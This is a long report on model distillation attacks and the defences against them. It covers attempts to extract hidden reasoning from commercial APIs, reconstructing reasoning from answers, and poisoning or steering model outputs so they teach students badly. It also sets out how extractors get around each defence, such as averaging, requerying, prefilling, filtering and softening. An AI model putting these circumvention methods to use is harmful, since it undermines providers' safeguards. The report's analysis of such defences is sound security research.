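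The results fit the way the defences work. Binding addresses attacks that recover earlier reasoning, which were easier than attacks on current reasoning before the update and harder after it. Protection against attacks on current reasoning relies more on the model's refusals and the classifiers, which make mistakes more often than a cryptographic check does.

An extractor would choose whichever attack works best. If every attempt has an independent chance of success, collecting 100,000 traces of earlier reasoning would have taken about 185,000 attempts at a success rate of 54.0%, and would take 50 million at 0.2%. But the extractor could switch to current reasoning, where a success rate of 0.9% means about 11 million attempts. The most effective attack therefore takes about 60 times as many attempts as before, which is a large improvement but much less than the 270-fold increase for earlier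 reasoning alone.

Attempts aren't independent, so the averages are hard to apply to a determined extractor. A success rate of 0.2% could mean that every technique works once in 500 attempts, or that one technique in 500 works every time. In the second case, an extractor who found the working technique would use only that one. The laboratory that sent Claude 12,000 test requests was looking for this kind of technique. At OpenAI's new rates, a search of that size would produce 24 successes against earlier reasoning and 108 against current reasoning. OpenAI would have to find and block whatever those successes had in common before the extractor could repeat them at scale.

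Combining the results of six attackers also hides differences between them. If all six made the same number of attempts and only one ever succeeded, its success rate against current reasoning would be 5.4%. A better attacker model might do better still. Clubic reports that Anthropic, which has similar defences, doesn't know how long they will work against new techniques.

The comparison also changes both the model and its safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that version with the same attackers would help separate the newer model's effect from that of the API changes.

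The published percentages also don't measure the effect on honest users. A model could achieve a success rate of zero by refusing every request for an explanation, including legitimate ones. OKdiario describes OpenAI's efforts to preserve legitimate explanations but gives no figure for how often the new safeguards block them.

Some evidence comes from developers who have to work around these defences. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), an article on a Hong Kong technology site, reports what a researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the Chinese outlet 36Kr. The researcher said that getting usable training data could now take ten attempts where one used to be enough, and that teams also had to filter and clean the results. Another person, who works in the AI data business, thought the defences might affect Chinese model development more than chip restrictions do.

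These are anonymous opinions, and unwire.hk notes that the original text is no longer online. Still, the estimate of ten attempts is useful because the researcher had no obvious reason to flatter American companies. It is far below the 111 attempts per success that OpenAI's better remaining attack would need. The researcher may have been talking about several providers, or about training data in general. Extractors may also have turned to material that is easier to get, and some may be writing the missing reasoning themselves.

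### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

An extractor can give another model a question and the teacher's answer, then have it write the steps between them. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to write a monologue as if solving the problem for the first time. The model may use the answer as a guide but mustn't reveal having seen it. The student model then trains on the invented reasoning.

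Related methods use different inputs. *RECAST* (2026) is designed for APIs that return only answers, so it doesn't need a hidden reasoning channel to attack. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an earlier method, Trace Inversion, that learns to generate reasoning from the question, the answer and, where available, the provider's summary. A more detailed summary may therefore help extractors as well as customers.

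None of these methods has to recover what the teacher wrote. *TraceForge* aims for a trace that is useful for training and suits the student's family of models. To study what the traces contribute, it keeps Claude Fable 5's answers fixed and changes only the source of the reasoning. In a separate comparison, it keeps an OpenAI model's answers fixed and tests two ways of writing the traces. This design is better than comparing complete datasets, in which one teacher's answers might be more accurate.

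Encryption can't stop this kind of reconstruction, because the extractor doesn't use the encrypted block. But the reconstructed steps may leave out how the teacher found the answer. Suppose the teacher factors 8,051 into 83 × 97 by noticing that it equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), a trick that would help with other numbers. A model that already knows the answer could just write "try dividing by 83". The division is correct, but a student that copies this step doesn't learn how to find 83.

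The extractor's own model might rediscover the trick with the answer as a hint, but only if it is already close to having the skill. Reconstruction should therefore work best for problems that the extractor's model can almost solve, and worst for the rare abilities that make a frontier model worth copying. Extractors can filter out some bad traces by checking whether the steps lead to the answer, but "try dividing by 83" would pass this check.

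Rebuilt reasoning can also mislead in less obvious ways. *RECAST* cites 2023 research showing that models' written explanations can rationalise an answer after the fact and leave out what influenced it. A model that is given the answer in advance can easily do this, and an automatic filter may be unable to detect it if the reasoning is fluent and the conclusion correct.

OpenAI's student experiment suggests that an extractor doesn't need to reconstruct reasoning traces perfectly. A student trained on summaries, answers and tool calls, and then with reinforcement learning, did better at lower inference compute than one trained on the exact traces. Reconstructed traces might narrow the remaining gap, although the experiment didn't include them.

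### Users who want to see the reasoning

An insurer that uses a model to assess claims may need to find out why the model rejected one. A summary of the model's reasoning might show that it compared the repair cost with the policy limit but omit that it misread an amount in yen as dollars. An employee with the full trace would notice the mistake at once, but one with only the summary might have to recreate the calculation.

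Research on after-the-fact explanations shows that a trace is an imperfect record for this purpose. An insurer would often do better to ask for the figures and policy clauses the decision relied on and check those, although a trace can still reveal an obvious error. Researchers who study how models reason have no such substitute, because they want to examine the reasoning itself.

Customers also generally pay for reasoning tokens, even when they see only a summary. If a short answer uses 20,000 of them, the customer can't judge whether the model was solving a difficult problem or repeating itself. The customer could test whether a cheaper setting gives equally good answers, but reading a few traces would often be quicker.

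### Developers whose software broke

Anthropic's own apps handle preserved thinking blocks for people who use Claude through them. Developers who wrote software for the API have to deal with the blocks themselves, which is a burden for those who had good reasons to edit earlier parts of a conversation.

The most common reason is probably compaction. A coding agent may work for hours, until the conversation is too long for the model to read. The agent's software then replaces older messages with a summary. Other programs insert reminders into earlier messages or add a tool partway through, for example when the user grants access to a database. Each of these edits changes the context before later thinking blocks, so the API now rejects the request on the affected models and accounts.

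A developer can restore service by letting the API drop the blocks. The model may then have to repeat earlier reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of output tokens. If a model spends 8,000 tokens planning a repair and loses the plan after each of five edits, replanning could use up to 40,000 more. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a temporary measure.

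For the longer term, Anthropic offers features that make the same changes without editing earlier messages. Its compaction service can summarise old messages while keeping recent ones word for word, and developers can add or remove tools during a conversation. Both features were in beta when Anthropic described them, and it told developers to check whether each was available on their cloud platform. A company that had built its own compaction for legal documents, for example, would have to give up some control or lose earlier reasoning.

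Some developers benefit in return, because leaving earlier messages unedited makes every later request faster and cheaper. An API can store its computations for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them if the next request starts with exactly the same text, but editing an early message prevents this. Developers whose software already left earlier messages alone would have had little to change.

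The account and model checks cause fewer visible failures. When reasoning comes from an account that isn't linked, Anthropic's API drops it and continues without an error, though the next response may be slower and use more tokens. Accounts within the same parent organisation are linked automatically, so a company can usually move work between its teams. But a developer who wants an expensive model to plan a task and a cheaper one to do it may no longer be able to pass on the original reasoning. The developer can instead ask the expensive model to write a plan in its visible answer, which the cheaper model can read but an extractor can also collect.

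## Poisoned predictions: the first defences that corrupted answers

Extractors can train on whatever a provider still shows, so some researchers tried to make the answers themselves bad training data. They developed the idea between 2019 and 2021 for image classifiers, which return a probability for each class. The results predate current language models, whose APIs mostly return text. But small classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers could test each defence on several datasets and against several kinds of student model.

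Earlier defences had only rounded the probabilities or made the unlikely classes harder to rank, and they always preserved the top label, the class with the highest probability. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, tested the most extreme version, which returns only the top label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The largest loss was 23.4 points, for a classifier of 200 bird species, presumably because the probabilities also show which species look alike.

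### Turning the student's gradient

To reduce the student's loss, a training program uses the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. In prediction poisoning, the provider chooses the answer that turns the direction as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the change to the answer within a set limit:

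maximise over ỹ: ‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

subject to Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε

Here y is the model's true list of probabilities and ỹ is the list it returns, which must also be non-negative and add up to 1. G is a table with one row for each class k and one column for each of the student's parameters. Each entry gives the rate at which the logarithm of the student's probability for that class changes with that parameter. Gᵀy is the direction in which the true answer pushes the parameters, and Gᵀỹ is the direction in which the altered answer pushes them. The double bars denote length, and dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. The expression equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they coincide, 2 if they form a right angle and 4 if they are opposite. The limit ε can be at most 2, which allows any answer.

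Suppose a classifier has three classes, and the student's only parameters are its three scores. The push on each score is then the probability in the answer minus the student's current probability:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student's current probabilities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Push from the true answer | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Altered answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
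| Push from the altered answer | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The altered answer moves 0.2 from "cat" to "dog", a total change of 0.4. Its top label is still "cat", so an honest user who reads only the label sees no change. But the student no longer learns to raise its probability for "cat", and it wrongly learns to raise its probability for "dog". The original and altered pushes are at right angles, since 0.2 × 0 + (−0.1) × 0.1 + (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0. A small step in the new direction therefore brings the student no closer to the true answer. No other answer within a limit of 0.4 would turn the push further.

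A real provider doesn't know the extractor's student, so Orekondy and colleagues calculated G from a stand-in network. An untrained one with random parameters worked best. They also replaced the exact search with a faster one. It tries each answer that gives a single class all the probability, picks the one that turns the push furthest, and mixes as much of it into the true answer as the limit allows. In the example, this gives probabilities of 0.525, 0.4 and 0.075, which turns the push by 79 degrees instead of 90.

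The team defended six classifiers, which covered digits, clothing, birds, everyday objects and two sets of small photographs, and allowed the extractor 50,000 queries. The strongest attack was Knockoff Nets, which sends real photographs from other collections. For handwritten digits, the defence cut the accuracy of this attack's copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while lowering the provider's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also cut the accuracy of a copy made by an attack that uses artificial variations, from 87.3% to 35.7%. For birds, it cut the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy from 65.1% to 41.9% and lowered the provider's by two points.

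The provider could lose so little because a classifier usually gives its top label a higher probability on the images it was built for than on an extractor's. A limit just below 1 lets the provider move almost half of the probability. If the classifier gives "7" a probability of 1, "7" keeps slightly more than 0.5 and remains the top label. If it gives an unfamiliar picture 0.6 for "7" and 0.3 for "1", moving a little over 0.15 from "7" to "1" makes "1" the top label. The same limit can therefore preserve most honest users' labels and still corrupt many of the extractor's.

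The stand-in network has to perform a separate calculation for each class. This raised the time per answer from about 0.9 to 6.5 milliseconds for digits, and from 5 to 816 milliseconds for the 256 classes of everyday objects. At that rate per class, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need more than a minute and a half to produce each token. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* notes that defences of this general kind may need extra computing and careful tuning.

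### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Prediction poisoning changes the answers to all queries, including those from honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed giving false answers only to inputs unlike those the model was built for. They assumed the extractor has few suitable images and must send artificial or unrelated ones.

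Their detector uses the highest probability in the model's answer, m. They first trained the classifier on additional, unrelated images to give every class the same probability when it sees something unfamiliar, which widens the gap between the two kinds of input. The provider then returns

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 · (m − τ)))

where f is the real model, g a second model that gives wrong answers, and τ a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an input with m = 0.91 gets an α of about 0.00005, so almost the whole answer comes from the real model. At m = 0.89, almost all of it comes from the other one. To build the second model, they trained a network to give the correct class a low probability.

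The separate model was meant to fix a weakness in prediction poisoning. Kariyappa and Qureshi raised the limit on how much that defence could change answers until the provider's accuracy fell to zero, yet copies of the digit and flower classifiers still reached close to 50% accuracy. The altered answers were wrong but still varied with the true ones, so a student model could learn from them. Answers from an unrelated model give the student much less information about the true ones.

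They tested both defences on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and photographs of 17 kinds of flower. Adaptive misinformation lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, while lowering accuracy for honest users by under 0.5%. In the most striking comparison, the copy of the flower classifier was 14.3% accurate under adaptive misinformation and 63.6% accurate under prediction poisoning. But the provider's accuracy in that comparison fell from 98.2% without a defence to about 91%, so honest users would have got roughly seven more wrong answers in every hundred. Against an extractor who used artificial variations and trained only on top labels, adaptive misinformation did only about as well as prediction poisoning or slightly better.

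Average accuracy probably understates the harm to some honest users. The test images resembled the training images, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would treat a gardener who photographs a wilted tulip in poor light. The detector may classify that picture as unfamiliar, and the gardener would then receive, without warning, an answer from a model built to be wrong. Under prediction poisoning, the same gardener would get a distorted version of the real model's answer. A language-model provider that serves false data to accounts it suspects also risks misleading honest users.

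### Teachers trained to mislead

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, built the defence into the model itself. They called the result a "nasty teacher". They began with a normally trained network A and trained a second network, T, to minimise

L = CE(T(x), label) − ω · τ² · KL(T(x), A(x))

CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct label. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two networks' probabilities differ after softening with a temperature τ, and ω sets its weight. Because of the minus sign, training rewards T for differing from A. The CE term keeps the correct class on top, so T can differ mainly in how it ranks the wrong ones. Shown a dog, a normal network typically gives only "dog" a high probability, whereas a nasty teacher may give "bird" a high probability too.

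A nasty teacher needs no extra calculation when it answers a query. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one nasty teacher scored 77.42%, compared with 77.44% for its normal counterpart. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, nasty teachers scored about one to 2.6 points lower than normal ones. These figures count only the top label, so they don't measure how much the defence harms a customer who uses the probabilities.

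The students' accuracy fell much more. On CIFAR-100, a small network called MobileNetV2 reached 69.1% when trained on labels alone, 73.1% with a normal teacher and 3.5% with the nasty teacher. A larger student's accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 74.8%. Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker students rely more on the teacher's guidance.

The collapse to 3.5% exaggerates the protection, because the extractor in this experiment already had the training images and their correct labels. Anyone who saw such a result would stop using the teacher and train on those labels alone, which gives 69.1%. The defence therefore took away only the four points that the teacher would have added. The team also tested an extractor who had no training images and had to generate them. On CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.2%. This is a more realistic measure of the defence's effect on someone who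 depends on the teacher, and it still leaves them with a fairly good model.

### How extractors can recover the signal

The easiest response for someone copying a model is to discard the probabilities and train on the top labels. This completely defeated a version of prediction poisoning that could not change the top label, and copies recovered up to their full original accuracy. The ordinary version still lowered accuracy by nine points on CIFAR-10, because some of the top labels were wrong. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) presents a successor called gradient redirection, which can push the copy in a direction the provider chooses. Copies trained only on top labels did worse than others under mild versions of this defence but better under aggressive ones. In most cases, the defence still increased their errors.

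Extractors can also repeat a query and average the answers. This works well against random noise. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 answers reduces the error to about a tenth of its original size. But prediction poisoning with a fixed stand-in network returns the same altered answer each time, so repeating the query doesn't help. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a variation called the smoothing attack, which averages the answers to several modified copies of an input. Orekondy's team tried a similar attack on their own defence, using randomly cropped and mirrored images, and the defence withstood it.

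A more ambitious extractor can try to reverse the alteration. If it knows how the defence works, it can run its own model with and without the defence, then use the paired answers to train a program that converts altered answers back into true ones. *QUEEN* (2024), which presents a defence of the same name, identifies two such methods, D-DAE and pBayes, as the greatest threats to that defence.

In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) found two ways to recover useful information from nasty teachers. One is to soften the probabilities much more than usual. Suppose a teacher gives a cat picture scores of 10 for "cat", 9 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 4, these become probabilities of 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04, so the student learns that the picture is almost as likely to show a dog as a cat. At a temperature of 50, they become 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29.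 Averaging these with the correct label (1, 0, 0) gives 0.68, 0.18 and 0.15, which nearly removes the false peak for "dog" and leaves "cat" clearly ahead.

In the other method, the extractor trains a model to be accurate but to differ from the nasty teacher, may train another that differs from the first, and averages their outputs with the teacher's. The models have false peaks in different places, so averaging tends to cancel the peaks out while preserving real similarities between classes.

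With a nasty teacher on CIFAR-100, Jandial and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Student | Labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher, softened | Nasty teacher, series of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 58.4 | 62.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 3.2 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 74.0 | 75.2 |

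With both methods, every student recovered more than half of the gain it had got from a normal teacher, and the last student did slightly better than it had with the normal teacher. Other researchers had earlier tried changing the student's design, but this brought MobileNetV2 only to 66.9%, worse than using labels alone.

The new methods need some tuning. The team searched up to 144 combinations of settings, and a real extractor would need reliable test data to find the best one. But softening also helped when the student had no correct labels, raising ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 74.2%.

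### Why a limit on the answer limits the harm

In the cat example, a limit of 0.4 on the change let the provider turn the push by a right angle. With a limit of 0.2, the provider can turn it by at most 30 degrees, for instance by returning 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A small step in that direction still makes 87% as much progress as an equally long step in the true direction, because cos 30° is 0.87.

Orekondy and colleagues measured the same effect while training a copy on CIFAR-10, even though they gave the defence exact knowledge of the student's parameters. The defence turned the student's updates by an average of 4.4 degrees when changes to each answer were limited to 0.1, 15.9 degrees at 0.5 and 24.9 degrees at about 1. A turn of 24.9 degrees slows the student but still leaves it moving mostly in the right direction. The average turn exceeded a right angle only at the maximum limit of 2, where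 it reached 114.7 degrees and training made the copy worse. At that limit, a provider can return anything, and its answers are no longer much use to honest customers.

Nasty teachers involve the same trade-off, since a larger ω harms students more but also lowers the teacher's accuracy more. Jandial's team built a stronger nasty teacher for CIFAR-10 that lowered a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy from 79.7% to 73.2%, but the teacher's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.0%. Diao and colleagues argue that all three defences inherently bias the model's output, which can lower its quality for honest users.

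The most favourable results depended on the extractor's inputs being different from those of honest users. If both send the same kinds of image, a defence that gives honest users one additional wrong label in a hundred does the same to the extractor, which is usually too few to stop a student from learning well. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence explicitly relies on this difference in inputs, so an extractor with enough suitable images can largely avoid the defence. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later defence that doesn't assume such a difference and instead trains models to stay accurate on ordinary inputs while making them harder to copy.

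A test for unfamiliar inputs would do little to stop someone from extracting a language model, because they can send real users' requests, as Moonshot did. A text answer also contains no list of probabilities that a provider could distort without changing the top label, so later defences had to alter the words themselves.

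## Altering a language model's answers so that they teach badly

At many points in an answer, any of several tokens would be acceptable to the reader, and a provider can favour the ones that are worst for a student model to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find such tokens while the model is writing. The method resembles prediction poisoning, except that the provider changes which token it picks instead of the probabilities it reports.

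### How antidistillation sampling picks a token

As in prediction poisoning, the provider needs a stand-in for the extractor's student. Here it is a small language model called the proxy. The method works as follows:

1. The provider chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on it. It then computes the gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ), where θ stands for the proxy's parameters. Moving the parameters in the direction of g makes the proxy worse at the task.
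2. It saves a second copy of the proxy with parameters θ + εg, where ε is a tiny number. This copy is slightly worse at the task than the original.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies read the text so far and compute a probability for every candidate x. The provider calculates a harm score for each:

   Δ(x) = [ log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ) ] / ε

4. It draws the next token with probabilities proportional to

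   exp( log p_teacher(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x) )

   where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Steps 1 and 2 happen only once, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for every token.

The harm score measures how much more probable a token becomes when the proxy gets worse. This equals how much worse the proxy would get if it trained on the token, which is what the provider wants to know. Training on x moves the parameters a small step in the direction ∇log p(x; θ), which changes the loss at a rate of ∇ℓ · ∇log p(x; θ). Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ℓ raises log p(x; θ) at the same rate. Calculating the harm directly would take a separate gradient and a new loss measurement for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing the two copies takes only two runs of the proxy, which cover all the tokens at once.

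The added term works as a bonus for tokens that would harm the proxy's training, although Savani and colleagues call it a penalty. A token gets a positive score if training on it would raise the proxy's loss, which makes the teacher more likely to write it, while a token that would help the proxy gets a negative score and becomes less likely.

Suppose the teacher is about to start a sentence with "So", "Now" or "Well". The proxy gives "Now" a probability of 0.2000 and its worsened copy gives it 0.2028. With ε = 0.0001, the harm score is ln(0.2028 / 0.2000) / 0.0001, or about 139. At a strength of λ = 0.005, this becomes a bonus of 0.7. If the other two words score about zero and the temperature is 1, the probabilities change like this:

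| | So | Now | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bonus | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Weight (probability × e^bonus) | 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.10 |
| New probability | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

"Now" has become as likely as "So", and few readers would object to it. But the method scores the whole vocabulary, including words that make no sense in the sentence. A token with a probability of one in a million normally never appears, but a bonus of 14 raises its weight to 1.2, more than the original weights of all the other tokens combined.

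### What it does to the teacher and the student

Savani's team used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model of similar size as the student. The student and proxy come from different families, so the experiment tests whether harm to the proxy carries over to the student. The team trained the student on the teacher's solutions to school word problems from the GSM8K collection and harder competition problems from the MATH collection.

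Any method that spoils the teacher's work will harm the student, so the team compared antidistillation sampling with simply raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random. Raising the temperature brought the student below its pre-distillation accuracy only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at 70%. Libon and colleagues describe the same trade-off on GSM8K. When the teacher lost 20 percentage points, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, whereas a higher temperature that caused the same loss of accuracy in the teacher barely affected the student.

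Sample solutions from Savani's team show what a customer would see at three strengths:

| Strength λ | Teacher's accuracy | Sample of the teacher's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00248 | 82.0% | Readable and correct, with a few stray words |
| 0.00357 | 70.8% | The word "fiber" over and over, then a claim to handle only a certain kind of software request |
| 0.00650 | 28.4% | Mostly nonsense in several languages |

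After the strange reasoning in the middle row, the teacher solved the problem correctly, so the sample counts as a success. An accuracy of 70.8% therefore overstates how useful the output is to someone who wants to read the reasoning. The scoring method, called answer forcing, can also give a point to a response that never reached a conclusion, because the researchers append the words "Final Answer" to the output and let the model write a little more.

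Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tried the method on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. About 19% of the model's responses lacked a final answer and 10% got stuck in repetition. A slightly higher strength made the output much worse. They were testing the method as a rival to their own defence, but they chose the setting they considered the best compromise.

The proxy also slows the teacher down. In their test, the teacher wrote 14.6 tokens per second instead of 21.5, and its responses were twice as long. Twenty questions took 719 seconds instead of 200. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also calls the proxy's computation during generation a drawback and argues that a defence shouldn't make imitation harder merely by making the text worse.

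### A better-equipped extractor

Libon's team repeated the experiment with the same models and training procedure but gave the extractor more options. They used 5,231 GSM8K problems and five strengths of the defence, each weak enough that the teacher's accuracy stayed at 70% or higher.

| What the extractor does | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as received | Below its level before distillation at the higher strengths |
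| Deletes repetitive passages first | Above its level before distillation at all five strengths |
| Also sends at least twice as many queries as there are problems | Almost as good as without the defence at the three lowest strengths |
| Also supplies the first word of each answer | Almost as good as without the defence at all five strengths, given enough queries |

More queries help the extractor because the defence's effect varies by chance from one answer to the next. The teacher may ramble on one attempt and solve the same problem cleanly on the next, so the extractor can ask again when an answer is wrong. Asking again helped little when the total number of queries was fixed, because each repeated question replaced a different one. Most of the gain at that budget came from deleting the repetitions. Changing only the assumed number of queries can therefore shrink the apparent harm to the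 student from 40% to a few per cent.

Libon and colleagues propose assuming that an extractor sends as many queries as an honest customer would need to get correct answers, since the customer will also ask again after a wrong one. If the teacher answers correctly 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, the customer needs 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per correct answer. Real failures cluster on difficult problems, so the true average is higher. An extractor allowed as many attempts as this customer needs almost fully recovered the lost accuracy at the defence's higher strengths. Strengthening the defence therefore also gives the extractor a reason to send more queries, which the provider can't forbid without also stopping customers from getting correct answers.

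Supplying the first word raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. The defence has most effect where the teacher gives several words similar probabilities. In the example above, a bonus of 0.7 brought the second word level with the first. If the teacher had given the three words probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same bonus would have raised the second only to 0.02. A sensible opening makes the teacher's next words more predictable, so the bonuses change fewer of them. DeepSeek's API offers this kind of prefill.

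The extractor knew when to ask again because every problem in the collection has a known answer. Someone collecting essays or legal advice would find this much harder to judge, though mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, are among the main targets of real campaigns. At strengths beyond those in the table, asking again hardly helped, but the teacher was then so bad that, at one of these settings, it gave no correct answer to a third of the problems in 16 attempts.

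Extractors can also change how they train. Libon and colleagues point to work by Allouah and co-authors, whose student gives more weight to the answers likely to teach it most. Defences of this type were much less effective against it than against a student that weights all answers equally. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the claim in its title on experiments with antidistillation sampling at three strengths and a student of only half a billion parameters, trained by both distillation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries gives the claim some support from a different setting, since reinforcement learning removed much of the difference between its two students.

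### Building the defence into the teacher

A provider can avoid running a proxy for every token by training the teacher itself to write text that is unhelpful for training a student. *DOGe* (2025), short for Defensive Output Generation, retrains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. The training rewards outputs that harm a proxy student and is designed to keep the teacher useful. It also treats reasoning tokens differently from others, presumably so that the final answer stays correct. The approach resembles the nasty teachers of 2021, but it targets students that see only text.

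The retrained teacher produces each token as fast as before, but in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's test it wrote an average of 1,465 tokens for a school word problem, compared with 247 for the original model. Answering twenty questions took more than five times as long. One response began sensibly, switched to Chinese in the middle of a percentage and then repeated a single Chinese character without end.

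The students still learned well. At the highest strength that left the teacher usable, a student trained on unfiltered output reached 91% with answer forcing, because the intact early part of each response contained the solution. This result comes from one teacher, and *DOGe* reports that the method protects effectively while preserving the teacher's usefulness.

*DOGe* also trains the defence into the model's last layer, which fixes its strength for every user. To vary the strength, a provider would have to train and run separate versions of that layer. With antidistillation sampling, it could instead set λ to zero for a hospital it has known for years and raise it for a new account with suspicious traffic.

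### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the teacher model reasons normally and another model then rewrites its reasoning. The new version must keep the correct answer and make sense to a reader, but be worse for training. The rewriting can also insert a watermark.

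The simplest version just tells the rewriting model what to achieve. A better one finds the instruction by trial and error. A language model proposes several instructions, and the team rewrites a set of solutions with each. They train proxy students on the results and score each instruction by

score = average over proxies of (accuracy with original solutions − accuracy with rewritten solutions)

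The language model receives the scores and generates new instructions, and the cycle repeats. The team also tried using gradients to change the reasoning word by word. This took more computation and worked less well, which is perhaps surprising because it targets the student's loss directly.

With the best instruction, all three student models (one to three billion parameters) scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The largest fall was 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. A defence that harms students this much while improving the service would be ideal for a provider.

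However, the teacher improved because the rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corrected its mistakes. The rewriting model had about 120 billion parameters, while the teacher had 7 billion. A company defending its best model has no such larger model to do the rewriting, and a weaker one could introduce errors. When Jiang used a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the teacher's programming score fell by 9% to 12%. Ma and colleagues found their method better than both antidistillation sampling and *DOGe*, but neither of those methods had help from a large model.

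Their results also seem to contradict Jiang's observation that text keeps its training value when it is rewritten without changing its meaning. Jiang's paraphrasing model only had to vary the wording, whereas Ma's had to make the text hard to learn from. Jiang's student was also larger and already good at following instructions. Together, the experiments suggest that a provider can, to some extent, make text less useful for training while keeping it readable, but that varying the wording at random isn't enough.

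An extractor might rewrite the text again to undo the damage. Ma's team tried this with Parrot, a small paraphrasing tool, and the students got even worse, probably because the tool broke up the remaining structure. Giving more weight to the most informative steps also made them worse. Neither test is very demanding, since an extractor with the means to train a competitive model could use a capable language model to repair the reasoning. The team acknowledges that the harm might not extend to students unlike the proxies, and that most of its experiments cover only ordinary fine-tuning.

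Rewriting also makes the customer wait, because the second model needs the finished reasoning before it can start, and the provider pays to generate the text twice. A gentler method by Ding and co-authors removes the model's "self-talk", such as "hmm" and "wait", and states each intermediate conclusion before the step that leads to it. Ma and colleagues consider this method better at preserving the meaning but find that it has little effect on student models.

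*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few passages that strongly influence the answer, to make the defence hard to notice. An extractor who recognises damaged reasoning can discard it before training. Most of the teacher's text also stays unchanged, which should suit honest readers better than stray words on every line.

### Answers in a misleading style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite research indicating that small student models learn much of their apparent reasoning ability by copying the teacher's style. Their defence therefore corrupts the style and tries to leave the content correct. It alters answers only for users whom a detector has flagged.

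The altered answers come in four styles. A "scratchpad" answer reads like someone thinking aloud in informal prose. A "distractor" answer begins with an unrelated subject, such as marine biology, then drops it and solves the problem. A "dead-end" answer reaches a wrong result, retracts it and starts again. A "jargon" answer replaces ordinary words with obscure technical ones. A secret key determines the style for each request, so an extractor who repeats a question may get an answer in a different style.

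Writing "use jargon" in a hidden instruction would be easier, but a user could tell the model to ignore it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay instead change the numbers that pass through the model while it writes. They first collect plain and stylised answers to 200 problems and average the model's internal numbers over each set. The difference between the averages is a vector v that points from plain writing towards the style. While the model answers a flagged user, they replace its internal vector x with

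x′ = x + α · ‖x‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. With α = 0.07, each vector moves by 7% of its own length towards the style. The defence does this in two of the model's 48 layers, and in most cases only for the first 50 to 150 tokens, after which the model returns to normal reasoning. In one test, a user's instruction to write in plain English overrode a hidden request for jargon but not the change to the internal numbers.

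Preparing all four styles took less than five minutes, and on software built for fast generation the model produced as many tokens per second as before. The effect on students was modest. On GSM8K, the accuracy of three students fell by between 9% and just over 11%, and that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger student, fell by 6% to 7%. On MATH, the losses ranged from about 6% to 12%. A single style could do more harm than this, as when Distractor alone cut one student's accuracy on GSM8K by 32%. But no style was the most harmful for every student and task, so a provider that doesn't know the extractor's plans can't easily choose the best one.

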